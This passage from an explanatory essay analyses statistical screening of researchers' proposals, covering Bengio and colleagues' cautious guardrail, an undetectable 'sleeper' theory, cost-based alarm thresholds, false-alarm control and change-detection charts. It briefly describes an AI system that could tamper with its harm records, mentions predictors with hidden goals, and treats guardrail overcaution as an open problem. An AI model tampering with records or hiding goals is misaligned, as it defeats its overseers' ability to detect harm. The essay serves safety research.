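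The proof looks at the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior. For the earlier researcher with a harm probability of 20%, the reciprocal is 5. It would fall to 2 after a signal and rise to 5.125 after a quiet proposal. If the programme really is hazardous, the average reciprocal after the next proposal is

0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 5.125 = 5,

which is where it started. By Ville's inequality, the true theory's posterior therefore has at most a probability *d* of ever falling to *d* times its prior.

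To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if

its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all more probable theories).

Here α is a cut-off for plausibility, unlike the α in Wald's test, which was a false-alarm rate. Suppose three theories have posteriors of 70%, 20% and 10%, and α is 0.15. The guardrail keeps the second theory because 20% is more than 0.15 × 90%, but drops the third because 10% is less than 0.15 × 100%. With α at 1, it keeps only the most probable theory. As α approaches 0, it keeps increasingly improbable theories.

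The harm bound follows almost immediately. If α is less than *d* × P(true theory), then with probability at least 1 − *d* the true theory is always in the plausible set. The true probability of harm is then never higher than the highest one in the set:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | theory) among the retained theories.

This holds for every action at every point in the record. Since nobody knows the true theory's prior, a designer has to choose the least probable theory worth protecting against and set α low enough to cover it.

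### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit, a simulated gambling machine with several arms that pay out at different rates. Theirs had 10 arms, each described by 10 yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features paid. Each arm's rewards varied around an average equal to the number of paying features it had. If a reward exceeded a set limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The agent preferred arms that it expected to pay well, so its goal conflicted with safety.

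There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, and each was a theory with the same prior. Every reward gave the agent evidence about the list. An episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the experiment ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. Four guardrails decided which arms the agent could pull, each with the same kind of limit on the probability of an explosion:

- The cautious guardrail used the highest harm probability in the plausible set.
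- A second guardrail multiplied each theory's posterior by its harm probability and used the theory with the largest product.
- The averaging guardrail weighted every theory's harm probability by its posterior.
- The "cheating" guardrail knew the true theory.

With α close to 1, the cautious guardrail rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. It rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions but also little reward. The guardrail with the largest product was similarly restrictive. At intermediate values of α, the cautious guardrail performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

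The cheating guardrail had perfect knowledge, but it still had a high rate of explosions when the limit was as loose as 10% per action. If every action carried a 10% risk, 25 actions would produce an explosion 93% of the time.

The settings with a mathematical guarantee are among the most cautious. With 1,024 equally probable theories, a 90% guarantee requires an α below about 1 in 10,000. For larger values of α, the estimates were at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem required, but this overall result came from less dangerous actions. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

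### A theory that a clean record cannot refute

Bengio and colleagues do not apply their guardrail to human researchers, so using it on a research record is an extrapolation, and the numbers here are again invented. Suppose a screener keeps three theories of a researcher:

- Legitimate work draws signals on 1% of proposals and has a prior of 99.98%.
- An openly hazardous programme draws signals on 4% and has a prior of 1 in 10,000.
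- A "sleeper" behaves exactly like a legitimate researcher until one final step, such as growing a modified virus in quantity, and then uses the result to cause harm. This theory also has a prior of 1 in 10,000.

Let α be 1 in 100,000. A typical honest record pushes the openly hazardous theory out of the plausible set after about 139 proposals, or eight months. The sleeper theory is different because it gives every proposal before the final step the same probability as legitimate work does. Each likelihood ratio between the two is 1, so

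P(sleeper | record) / P(legitimate | record) = P(sleeper) / P(legitimate).

After twenty years of honest work, the sleeper theory still has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 and remains in the plausible set. Only a suspicious record could remove it, by making the openly hazardous theory so probable that the other two have almost no probability left.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a more optimistic theorem, that the true theory's posterior probability approaches 100% as data accumulate. The theorem assumes that observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that no two theories predict the same distribution. The sleeper theory breaks the second assumption, because up to the final step it predicts the same record that legitimate work would produce.

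Suppose the researcher now proposes the final step. If the work is legitimate, the chance of serious harm is 0.001%, and under the sleeper theory it is 90%. An institution that allows at most a 1% chance of harm would get these answers from the different guardrails:

| Guardrail | Harm probability it uses | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all theories | 0.01% | Allow |
| Cautious, α = 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | Allow |
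| Cautious, α = 1 in 100,000 | 90% | Block |
| Largest product of posterior and harm | 90% | Block |

Each guardrail gives essentially the same answer after twenty honest years as after one. If the priors are right, about 10,000 researchers with honest-looking records would reach this step for every sleeper who does. The averaging guardrail lets them all through, including the sleeper, and the strict guardrail blocks them all. Which mistake is worse depends on the size of the harm and the cost of a review.

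Raising α to 1 in 1,000 avoids the problem by excluding the sleeper theory from the start. The openly hazardous theory also starts outside the set at that cut-off, but two signals within the first 17 proposals would bring it in, while nothing in the record can bring in the sleeper theory. The harm bound doesn't cover the sleeper theory either, because the bound requires α to be below *d* times the theory's prior, and *d* is at most 1. Any α low enough to guarantee protection against a sleeper also keeps the sleeper theory in the set for every honest researcher.

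A simplicity rule can lower the prior of such theories, but it doesn't let a clean record refute them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out a broader plan for a non-agentic "Scientist AI", favours simple theories that fit the data, such as those with short descriptions. A sleeper theory needs a longer description than a theory of legitimate work because it adds a hidden purpose. If each extra binary digit of description halves the prior, about 13 extra digits would bring it down to roughly 1 in 10,000, but that penalty applies only once, at the start.

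An early accident can also permanently raise the probability of a false theory. Bengio and colleagues use a pair of theories that differ only on the first observation to show that their limit on the true theory's posterior is close to the best possible. Suppose one theory is that the researcher is a sleeper who is careless on the first proposal, with a 4% chance of a signal, and then imitates honest work perfectly. If an honest researcher's first proposal draws a signal by chance, this theory's probability will rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000, and no amount of later honest work will lower it.

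There is a good argument for keeping theories that the data cannot refute. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that learns about harm from recorded outcomes. One theory is that the records show real harm, and another is that harm is whatever the records show. The two theories predict the same data unless someone tampers with the records, and by then it may be too late to learn which is right. A guardrail with a low enough α will very probably keep both theories, so it can block the first attempt at tampering. A sleeper's final step is dangerous for the same reason, since the first evidence may be the harm itself.

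### How the institution writes its list

The guardrail blocks the final step because the sleeper theory predicts harm from a recognisable kind of proposal. A cautious guardrail could therefore let a vaccine project run for years and still block the experiment it was leading up to. If the theory instead predicted only that one of the researcher's 4,000 career proposals, at random, would cause harm, its harm probability for any single proposal would be about 0.025%, and the guardrail would allow all of them.

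The guardrail's result can also depend on how theories are divided. If an institution wrote a separate sleeper theory for each of the 4,000 proposals and split the prior of 1 in 10,000 equally among them, each would start at 1 in 40 million. All of them would fall outside the plausible set at an α of 1 in 100,000, although together they describe the same suspicion. Splitting a theory can therefore change the maximum over a plausible set, while an average over theories stays the same.

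A more serious failure occurs when the true theory is not on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum commentary on the harm bound, objects that the bound guarantees nothing in that case, and that checking whether the list contains an adequate theory of the world is nearly the same as solving the original safety problem. Bengio and colleagues openly state that the bound requires the true theory to be on the list. They note that when it is missing and the data are independent, the posterior can settle on the theories closest to the truth. But the theory that best predicts the record may still be badly wrong about harm.

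The posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. In the running example, the same would happen to an honest laboratory if the screener considered only signal rates of 1% and 4% and the laboratory's true rate were at the break-even point of about 2.2%. Over an endless record, the laboratory would look almost certainly innocent at some times and almost certainly hazardous at others, even though its work had not changed.

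### Evidence that could clear the final step

To tell a sleeper from a legitimate researcher, an institution needs evidence that is more likely under one theory than the other, such as the result of inspecting freezers, equipment and notebooks. Suppose an inspection would find something wrong in 95% of sleepers' laboratories and 5% of legitimate ones. A clean inspection would then divide the odds that the researcher is a sleeper by 19, lowering the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 190,000. That is low enough to remove the sleeper theory from the plausible set at an α of 1 in 100,000, which twenty clean years could not do.

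The result depends on how well the sleeper can hide. If each inspection detected only 30% of sleepers, it would take eight clean inspections to remove the theory, and only if each had an independent chance of finding the evidence. Eight visits that overlook the same locked freezer provide little more evidence than one. There is always another theory in which the sleeper passes every inspection, but it has a lower prior because it requires more skill or luck. At some point the institution has to treat such theories as too improbable to act on, and α sets that point.

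Blocking the proposal gives no such evidence, because nobody learns whether the final step would have been harmless. The theory that caused the block is therefore not ruled out. In the bandit experiment, the agent could learn about a forbidden arm from other arms with the same features. A researcher's routine proposals provide no comparable information about the final step, because under the sleeper theory that step is an exception.

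### Bounding the caution

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple theories can fit an arbitrarily large set of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They ask whether a guardrail can avoid underestimating harm without greatly overestimating it, and whether one can limit how much overestimation hampers the agent. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour.

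When a research record is being scored, a mentor could help test only some theories of harm. A mentor such as a trusted laboratory could perform an experiment safely, which would be evidence against the theory that the experiment is inherently dangerous. But that success is not evidence about what this particular researcher will do with the result. To address that worry, the mentor would have to supervise the final step or take custody of the material.

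Related research shows what a mentor can achieve under stronger assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that tries to maximise its chance of getting through every round without an irreparable mistake. It proves that, in general, any such learner must either ask the mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that the learner could learn if mistakes were harmless, the share of rounds in which it asks for help can approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to learners that also pursue rewards. They mostly follow a default method and ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

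That would help long-running projects, because reviews would become rarer as the mentor's past decisions covered more of the work. The sleeper problem would remain, because a proposal can look familiar when an honest colleague once made it, and the mentor's approval of that earlier proposal would be misleading evidence of the present researcher's purpose.

The main follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different problem. It argues that a certain way of training a predictor is very unlikely to give it hidden goals of its own. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads and where much of the team works, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that such a predictor could examine the actions, responses and history of other AI systems and block harmful ones. LawZero says the safety argument does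 not cover deliberate misuse by people. The argument concerns how often training produces a dangerous predictor and sets no limit on how many harmless actions a guardrail would block.

The 2026 guardrail replaces the highest estimate from a plausible set with one predictor's probabilities. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount compared with withholding it. The predictor may take past queries into account. In the example of the final step, suppose the 0.001% risk under legitimate work would exist even if the step were blocked. Allowing the step then raises the overall probability of harm from 0.001% to 0.01%, which adds about 2.3 to the log-odds. A guardrail with a limit of 2 would block the step, and one with a limit of 3 would allow it. A longer clean record would not change either decision, because the sleeper's share of the probability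 stays the same.

Bengio and colleagues also recognise that many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases were additive, the total increase would be 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. A limit of 0.1 per answer would stop none of them. They suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, but this requires knowing how the increases combine. They leave running totals, changing limits and resets between episodes to future work.

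## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

A limit such as a 1% chance of harm need not be arbitrary, because an institution can derive it from the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let C_false be the cost of acting against a legitimate researcher, and C_miss the cost of leaving a hazardous programme alone. If the posterior harm probability is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

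*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

This rule doesn't depend on the length of the record. A 5% probability justifies the same action after 50 proposals as after 5,000, because a calibrated posterior already accounts for the proposals that showed no warning signs. If an institution thinks it has to raise the threshold for its longest-serving researchers, its probabilities are likely wrong, and it should correct those instead.

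The rule assumes that the action works. If reviews uncovered only half of hazardous programmes, they would prevent only half the harm that misses would cause, and the threshold would roughly double.

### Two actions, two thresholds

A review harms a legitimate researcher much less than a suspension does, so the two need different thresholds. Suppose missing a hazardous programme is 1,000 times as bad as a needless review and 10 times as bad as a wrongful suspension. A review is then justified when the probability that a programme is hazardous exceeds 1/1,001, and a suspension when it exceeds 1/11. If 1 in 10,000 programmes is hazardous, the likelihood ratio has to reach about 10 for a review and 1,000 for a suspension.

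| | Review | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harm probability at the threshold | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| Likelihood ratio at the threshold | 10 | 1,000 |
| Upper limit on legitimate researchers ever flagged | 10% | 0.1% |
| Approximate share flagged in the running example | 6% | 0.06% |
| Average proposals needed to flag a full-time hazardous programme | 89 | 267 |

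The upper limits come from Ville's inequality, and the last row ignores overshoot. If people make the final decision about suspension, as Feldman and colleagues propose, they should consider it at the second threshold.

A reviewer who opens a file when the probability of harm is 0.1% still has far too little evidence to suspend anyone. To justify a suspension, the review would have to find evidence that multiplies the odds by another 100, such as an unexplained stock of material that hazardous programmes are 100 times as likely as harmless ones to hold.

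The cost ratios are the weakest part of the calculation. An engineered pandemic could easily cost more than 1,000 times as much as a review. But if the ratio reaches 9,999, the threshold falls to the base rate, and under the rule the institution would have to review everyone before their first proposal. With the same ratio for wrongful suspensions, it would have to suspend everyone, which amounts to closing the service. C_miss should therefore be the harm that the action can be expected to prevent, allowing for the chance that the programme would have failed anyway or that a DNA supplier would have stopped it.

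### Why most alarms are false

Even small false-alarm rates can affect many people. In a population of 100,000 researchers that includes 10 hazardous programmes, the review threshold could flag up to about 10,000 legitimate researchers over their careers, and the suspension threshold up to 100. If all 10 programmes reach the suspension threshold and false alarms reach their limit, 10 of 110 suspensions are correct. That is 9.1%, the same as the harm probability at which the institution chose to act.

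Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the classic version of this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small site that logs a million entries a day, about 20 of them traces of intrusions (two intrusions, with about 10 entries each). Even if the software caught every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would leave only 66% of its alarms true. Catching only 70% of intrusions would lower that to 58%. The false-alarm rate matters much more. At 1 in 1,000, the site would get about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be true even if the software caught every intrusion.

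Axelsson worried most about how people would respond to false alarms. He knew of no experiments on operators of intrusion detectors, but studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also cited old advice that the way to defeat a burglar alarm is to break in during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

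By that standard, a suspension threshold at which 91% of alarms may be false looks very poor. For two-thirds of suspensions to be correct, there could be only 5 wrongful suspensions for every 10 hazardous programmes. That would require a likelihood ratio of about 20,000, and catching a full-time programme would then take an average of 382 proposals instead of 267.

Feldman and colleagues note that the anti-money-laundering rules behind their scheme allow for the fact that automatic detection cannot be perfect, but they give no figure for how many alerts are false. Such a figure would need careful interpretation, because a bank can count the alerts that its staff close without reporting a customer but often never learns which customers were laundering money.

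### When it pays to wait

The institution can usually wait for more proposals before acting, but the cost rule assumes that it must act now or never. This matters because, at the limit in the population figures, 100 wrongful suspensions do exactly as much harm as the 10 prevented misses would have done. Suspending researchers as soon as they reach 9.1% may therefore achieve nothing overall.

If the institution instead waits until the likelihood ratio reaches 10,000, which corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, it makes at most 10 wrongful suspensions, but catching a full-time programme takes about 89 more proposals on average. If no programme does harm during the extra delay, the institution is better off by the equivalent of 90 wrongful suspensions. Nine of the 10 programmes would have to do harm during the delay to cancel that gain.

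The timing of the harm also matters for a single file. Suppose a researcher's harm probability is 20%, well above the one-off threshold. Measured in wrongful suspensions, acting now has an expected cost of 0.8. The institution could instead wait for 50 more proposals and suspend the researcher only if at least one draws a signal. An honest researcher has a 39% chance of drawing one, and a hazardous one an 87% chance. If all the harm would come later than that, waiting has an expected cost of

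0.8 × 0.395 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.130 × 10 = 0.58,

so it is the better choice. But if the programme does its harm evenly over the next 200 proposals, a quarter of it will occur during the wait. The expected cost of waiting is then 1.01, and the institution should act at once. The break-even point is when about 13% of the harm would occur during those 50 proposals.

The mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a general version of this problem in the 1960s. In his model, a process is normal at first and has the same chance of turning abnormal at every step. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, explain that to minimise the chance of a false alarm plus a constant penalty for each step of delay, the institution should act when the posterior probability of a change reaches a fixed threshold. This threshold doesn't rise as the record grows either. But it depends on that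 penalty, so it generally differs from the one-off threshold, and the institution would usually have to compute it numerically.

A flat threshold makes sense as long as more evidence will keep arriving. If a researcher is about to leave, little more evidence will arrive, so the best threshold moves back towards the one-off rule.

When harm compounds, the alarm needs to come sooner. Halme and Koivunen describe a CUSUM chart by H. Vincent Poor for cases where the penalty for delay grows by a constant factor at each step. The chart adds the logarithm of that factor to the score at every step. In the running example, growth of 1% per proposal would slow the average fall in an honest researcher's score from 0.0166 to 0.0067 per proposal. If the growth exceeded about 1.7%, the score would rise on average even for honest work. An institution using this score should therefore not treat it as evidence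 about the person.

### What to hold fixed

An institution that does not trust its estimates of the base rate or the costs can choose a threshold by holding some measure of error or effort at a set level, but the choice of measure affects who bears the mistakes.

| What the institution fixes | Example for 100,000 researchers | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime false alarms per researcher | At most 0.1% ever suspended wrongly | The share of suspensions that are correct |
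| False alarms per year | 100 a year | A researcher's lifetime risk, which grows with the career |
| Share of alarms that are false | At most 10% | The evidence needed, which rises when hazardous programmes are rarer |
| Reviewers' workload | The 500 highest scores each year | The evidence that leads to a review |

A lifetime cap protects each researcher equally well whatever the base rate is. But if there is only one hazardous programme among the 100,000 researchers, rather than 10, the cap still allows up to 100 wrongful suspensions for at most one correct suspension.

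A yearly cap on false alarms is much weaker than a lifetime cap. Over 20 years, a cap of 100 a year allows 2,000 false alarms, while a lifetime cap allows 100 for the same researchers.

A fixed workload is easy to plan, and reviewing the highest harm probabilities first is sensible, but the threshold then depends on other people's records. In a quiet year, reviewers would open files with almost nothing worrying in them to fill their quota of 500, and in a bad year they would leave worrying files unopened. The institution can still use the cost rule to check whether the team is the right size. If many files above 0.1% go unread, it needs more reviewers.

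Some of these goals conflict. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that a monitor with a finite average run length (the mean number of proposals before a false alarm) cannot also guarantee a low share of false alarms whenever someone chooses to look. Even if no programme is hazardous, such a monitor will eventually raise an alarm, though a longer average run length delays it. Anyone who waits for that first alarm will then see only wrongly flagged programmes.

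They offer two ways out. One is to let the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring, a measure they call "error over patience". The other is to give up the finite average run length and use e-processes. The institution ranks its *K* researchers by score and finds the largest number *r* for which the top *r* researchers all score at least

*K* / (α × *r*),

where α is the permitted share of false alarms. It then flags those *r* researchers.

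With 100,000 researchers and α at 10%, the ranking method flags one researcher who stands out alone only if their score is at least a million. If 10 stand out together, each needs only 100,000. An institution that knew the base rate was 1 in 10,000 would need a likelihood ratio of about 90,000 to reach a harm probability of 90%, which is close to the ranking method's threshold for 10 researchers. The ranking method doesn't need a known base rate, because the number of very high scores is itself evidence of how common hazardous programmes are.

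### Spending an error budget over time

An institution that reviews records on set dates can divide its lifetime allowance of false alarms among those dates. Medical statisticians developed this idea, called error spending, for clinical trials. Pocock's method applies the same strict test at every look at the data, and the number of looks must be fixed in advance. In *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, Lan and DeMets (1983) instead have the investigator choose a function that sets how much of the total false-alarm probability the trial may have used by each point. The threshold at each look then depends only on that look and earlier ones, so the committee can change its schedule.

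The table shows their boundaries, in standard deviations, for a one-sided test with five equally spaced looks and a total false-alarm probability of 5%. A single test at 5% would use a boundary of 1.64.

| Look | Total spent, even spending | Boundary, even spending | Boundary, cautious early spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 4.23 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.22 | 2.89 |
| 3 | 3% | 2.12 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 4% | 2.03 | 1.96 |
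| 5 | 5% | 1.96 | 1.74 |

With even spending, each look adds 1% to the allowed chance of a false alarm, but the boundary still falls. Each look includes the earlier data, so many of the results that would be extreme at the second look have already crossed the boundary at the first. The boundary therefore has to be slightly lower to use up the next 1%.

DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, trace error spending to a trial of the heart drug propranolol with 3,837 patients. Its monitoring committee had planned seven looks at the data. At the sixth, the test statistic was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, and the committee stopped the trial almost a year early. Critics later pointed out that the committee had met by the calendar instead of after equal numbers of deaths, as the original method assumed. They also asked what would have happened if it had added a meeting. Error spending allows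 extra looks, but deliberately timing them to suit the results can double the false-alarm rate in the worst case.

The method is hard to apply to research records because it needs an estimate of the total amount of data, and a career has no planned size. One remedy is to give each year a smaller share of the false-alarm allowance than the year before, with shares that never add up to more than the total. For a lifetime cap of 0.1%, for example, year *k* could receive 0.1% / (*k* × (*k* + 1)). The first year gets 0.05%, the second about 0.017%, and the twentieth about 0.00024%.

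Suppose the institution tests each year's 200 proposals separately. The alarm threshold would then be 9 signals in the first year and 12 in the twentieth. A full-time hazardous programme has about a 41% chance of reaching 9 signals in a year and an 11% chance of reaching 12. The cap therefore protects honest researchers for as long as they stay, but it makes someone who turns to harmful work late in their career harder to catch.

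### Earning back the budget

Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, distinguish testing one question repeatedly as data arrive from testing a stream of different questions. An institution does both, because each researcher's record grows and new researchers keep arriving. If it divides a fixed total probability of false alarm among all researchers in the stream, the tests for later researchers become so strict that they will almost never detect harm.

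*Alpha-Investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) introduced a method of the same name that lets the false-alarm budget recover. Each test that raises no alarm uses up some of the budget, and each alarm adds to it. This makes sense if the goal is to limit the *share* of alarms that are false, because more alarms then leave room for more false ones.

Suppose an institution starts with a budget of 0.05 and adds 0.05 to it after each alarm. It tests the first researcher with a 1% chance of a false alarm. The test raises no alarm, so the budget falls by 0.01 / 0.99, to 0.0399. A second test at 1% also raises no alarm, and the budget falls to 0.0298. The third test raises an alarm, so the budget rises to 0.0798, and the institution can allow a higher chance of a false alarm in its next few tests. With these settings, the expected number of false alarms is at most 5% of one more than the expected number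 of alarms.

Alpha-investing limits the average number of false alarms divided by the average number of alarms, which is weaker than limiting the average share of alarms that are false. Suppose that in half of all years an institution raises one alarm, which is false, and in the other half it raises 99, all correct. On average, 0.5 of its 50 alarms a year are false, or 1%. But the average of the yearly shares is 50%, because in half the years the only person it flags is innocent. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) points out that alpha-investing does not in general control the average yearly share, and proposes two procedures, LOND and LORD, that control both measures.

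Hazardous programmes are so rare that alarms would barely replenish the false-alarm budget. If 100,000 tests produced 10 alarms, the total budget would be 0.55, or about 1 in 180,000 per test. At that threshold, a test based on likelihood ratios would need about 467 proposals from the average full-time programme to trigger an alarm.

Alpha-investing also seems unfair. A legitimate researcher would face a looser test, and so a higher risk of suspension, because the institution had just flagged someone else. Correct alarms on an open website could likewise loosen the test at a university and allow more false alarms there. Companies that run thousands of experiments on their web pages can reasonably pool errors in this way, but a low average error rate doesn't help a researcher who has been wrongly suspended. The ranking method has a milder form of the same problem, since other people's high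 scores lower the threshold. Either method would be easier to justify for choosing which files to review than for suspending people.

### Who bears the false alarms

A cap on each researcher's lifetime chance of a false alarm doesn't disadvantage prolific researchers much. Most of the false alarms it allows come within the first 400 proposals, so someone who makes 20 proposals a year for 20 years faces most of the risk that someone who makes 1,000 a year does. A constant rate of false alarms per proposal is much harder on prolific researchers. If 100,000 researchers average 200 proposals a year each, 100 false alarms a year is one for every 200,000 proposals. At that rate, a researcher who makes 200 proposals a year has a 2% chance of a false alarm over 20 years, and one who makes 1,000 a year has a 9.5% chance.

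Researchers in dangerous but legitimate fields face more false alarms if the baseline is even slightly too low for their work. If the screener assumes that honest work draws signals on 1% of proposals, 6% of laboratories that match that rate would cross the review threshold at some point in 20 years. Among laboratories whose honest work draws signals on 2% of proposals, roughly two-thirds would. Feldman and colleagues expect minimal friction because most researchers would continue without interruption after their initial approval. Even if that is true of researchers in general, it may not be true of virologists.

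Correct baselines would not remove the whole difference, because a miss may also do more harm in a dangerous field. If a hazardous programme in pathogen research would do 10 times as much harm as one elsewhere, the review threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, which is the base rate. Every pathogen researcher would then qualify for review from the first day. Scheduled inspections of every such laboratory would be fairer than waiting to inspect only those flagged by a score, because inspecting everyone doesn't imply suspicion.

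But false alarms can also do more harm in these fields. A review that delays a vaccine project during an outbreak harms many people besides the researcher. If this harm raised C_false tenfold, it would cancel the tenfold increase in C_miss, and the threshold would return to about 0.1%. An institution that raises C_miss for dangerous fields but uses the same C_false for everyone will review researchers in those fields too readily.

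## Can a risk score be reset or allowed to decay?

A long honest record makes a likelihood ratio slow to react. After 1,000 legitimate proposals, the log score in the running example is typically about −16.6. If the researcher's work then turns hazardous, the score rises by an average of 0.0259 per proposal, so it needs about

(6.91 + 16.6) / 0.0259 ≈ 907

proposals to reach the alarm boundary, or four and a half years. From zero it would need 267. After twenty honest years, it would need about 2,830 proposals, or 14 years.

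Years of ordinary work can lower a researcher's risk score enough to delay a later alarm. This delay is reasonable if the question is whether the researcher has been running a hazardous programme all along, because twenty years of ordinary work is strong evidence against that. But someone can recruit or blackmail an honest researcher, or steal their account. An institution that wants to catch such a change has to limit how far past work can lower the score.

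### A floor at zero

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple limit in 1954. His cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up log likelihood ratios in the usual way but never lets the total fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + log likelihood ratio of the new proposal).

However long the honest record, a hazardous programme then starts from zero or above.

Steiner and Woodall recommend this floor for monitoring surgeons, because charts without one can "build up credit" and miss a later deterioration. In one of their simulations, surgeons whose patients normally had a 10% death rate had six deaths in a row. Immediately afterwards, every CUSUM chart was above its alarm limit, compared with 32% of the charts without a floor.

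The floor removes the lifetime cap on false alarms. The cap relies on treating the score like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. Adding a floor is like topping the gambler's money back up to $1 whenever it falls below that. With enough top-ups, the gambler will eventually reach $1,000, and in the same way an honest researcher who stays long enough will eventually trigger an alarm. Statisticians therefore describe a chart with a floor by its average run length instead.

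The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, makes this easier to calculate. It gives the gambler a new dollar before every proposal:

new total = (old total + 1) × likelihood ratio of the new proposal.

Each dollar is bet in a fair game, so after *n* proposals by an honest researcher the gambler's expected holding is *n* dollars. If the alarm goes off at $1,000, the gambler must on average have received at least $1,000 by then. The gambler receives one dollar per proposal, so the average run length is at least 1,000 proposals, or five years' work. A CUSUM chart in effect follows only the most successful of these dollars. Its value never exceeds the Shiryaev-Roberts total, so with the same threshold its average run length is also at least 1,000 proposals.

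Even if the average time to a false alarm were five years, many honest researchers would trigger one much sooner. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, explain that with independent observations and a high threshold, the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution. If the average were exactly 1,000 proposals, or five years, about 18% of honest researchers would trigger an alarm in their first year and 98% within twenty years. Among 100,000 researchers, there would be about 20,000 false alarms a year.

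### What the floor costs in practice

CUSUM's average run length can be far longer than the guaranteed minimum. If the screener knows the signal rates exactly, as in the running example, a CUSUM chart with a boundary of 6.91 has an average run length of about 100,000 proposals. The Shiryaev-Roberts total reaches $1,000 much sooner, after about 1,600 honest proposals on average, so it needs a higher boundary for a fair comparison.

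The table compares CUSUM with the test that has no floor. The delays are averages for a full-time hazardous programme and allow for overshoot.

| Test | Honest researchers flagged in 20 years | Proposals to an alarm, hazardous from the start | Proposals to an alarm, after ten honest years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor, boundary 6.91 | 0.06% | 286 | 1,570 |
| CUSUM, boundary 6.91 | 4% | 250 | 250 or fewer |
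| CUSUM, boundary 10.6 | 0.1% | 390 | 390 or fewer |

The last row is probably the best choice for an institution that worries about late changes. Careers are finite, so the institution needs to cap false alarms over a career rather than indefinitely. Raising the boundary to 10.6 brings the false-alarm rate over twenty years back to 0.1%. This option detects a programme that was hazardous from the start about six months later, but it detects a change that comes after a decade almost six years sooner.

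CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts are both provably optimal, but for different goals. Among all charts with the same average run length, CUSUM has the shortest average delay in the worst case, which includes the most misleading possible record before the change. Pollak and Tartakovsky prove in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) that Shiryaev-Roberts is best when the change comes in the distant future and the institution restarts the chart from scratch after every alarm. That setting fits an institution willing to review many false alarms to catch a real change quickly, but it is poorly suited to suspensions because each false alarm would do serious harm.

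### When normal work has no exact description

These figures again assume that honest work draws signals on exactly 1% of proposals. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) extends the two charts to cases where the screener has only a list or range of possible descriptions of honest work. The method starts a new e-process at every proposal, so each one tests only the work from that point on. Adding the e-processes gives a version of Shiryaev-Roberts, and taking the largest gives a version of CUSUM.

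Shin and colleagues call the result an e-detector. Whenever the screener stops, its expected value under honest work is at most the expected number of proposals screened by then. An alarm threshold of 1,000 therefore still guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 proposals, even if honest signal rates drift within the permitted range. In such cases the screener often can't calculate a tighter boundary for CUSUM. When that happens, Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev-Roberts version, which has the same guarantee and reaches the same boundary at least as soon as CUSUM does.

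The guarantee also limits the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* proposals to at most *m*/*A*, where *A* is the alarm threshold. To keep that chance at or below 0.1% over 4,000 proposals, the institution would set *A* at 4 million. The log boundary is then 15.2, and a full-time programme takes about 587 proposals to reach it, ignoring overshoot, which is about 200 more than if the signal rates were known exactly.

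The screener can even restore a permanent cap on the chance of a false alarm by dividing a single dollar among all the possible starting points, instead of staking a new dollar at every proposal. The total stake never exceeds $1, so Ville's inequality applies again. But later starting points receive smaller and smaller stakes, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. With one standard way of dividing the dollar, detecting a programme that began after ten honest years would take about 750 proposals.

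Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give a method that doesn't require specifying in advance which behaviour is normal. Applied to signals, it would add up the evidence against each possible constant signal rate from every starting point, then use the smallest total. An alarm would mean that no single rate fits the whole record well.

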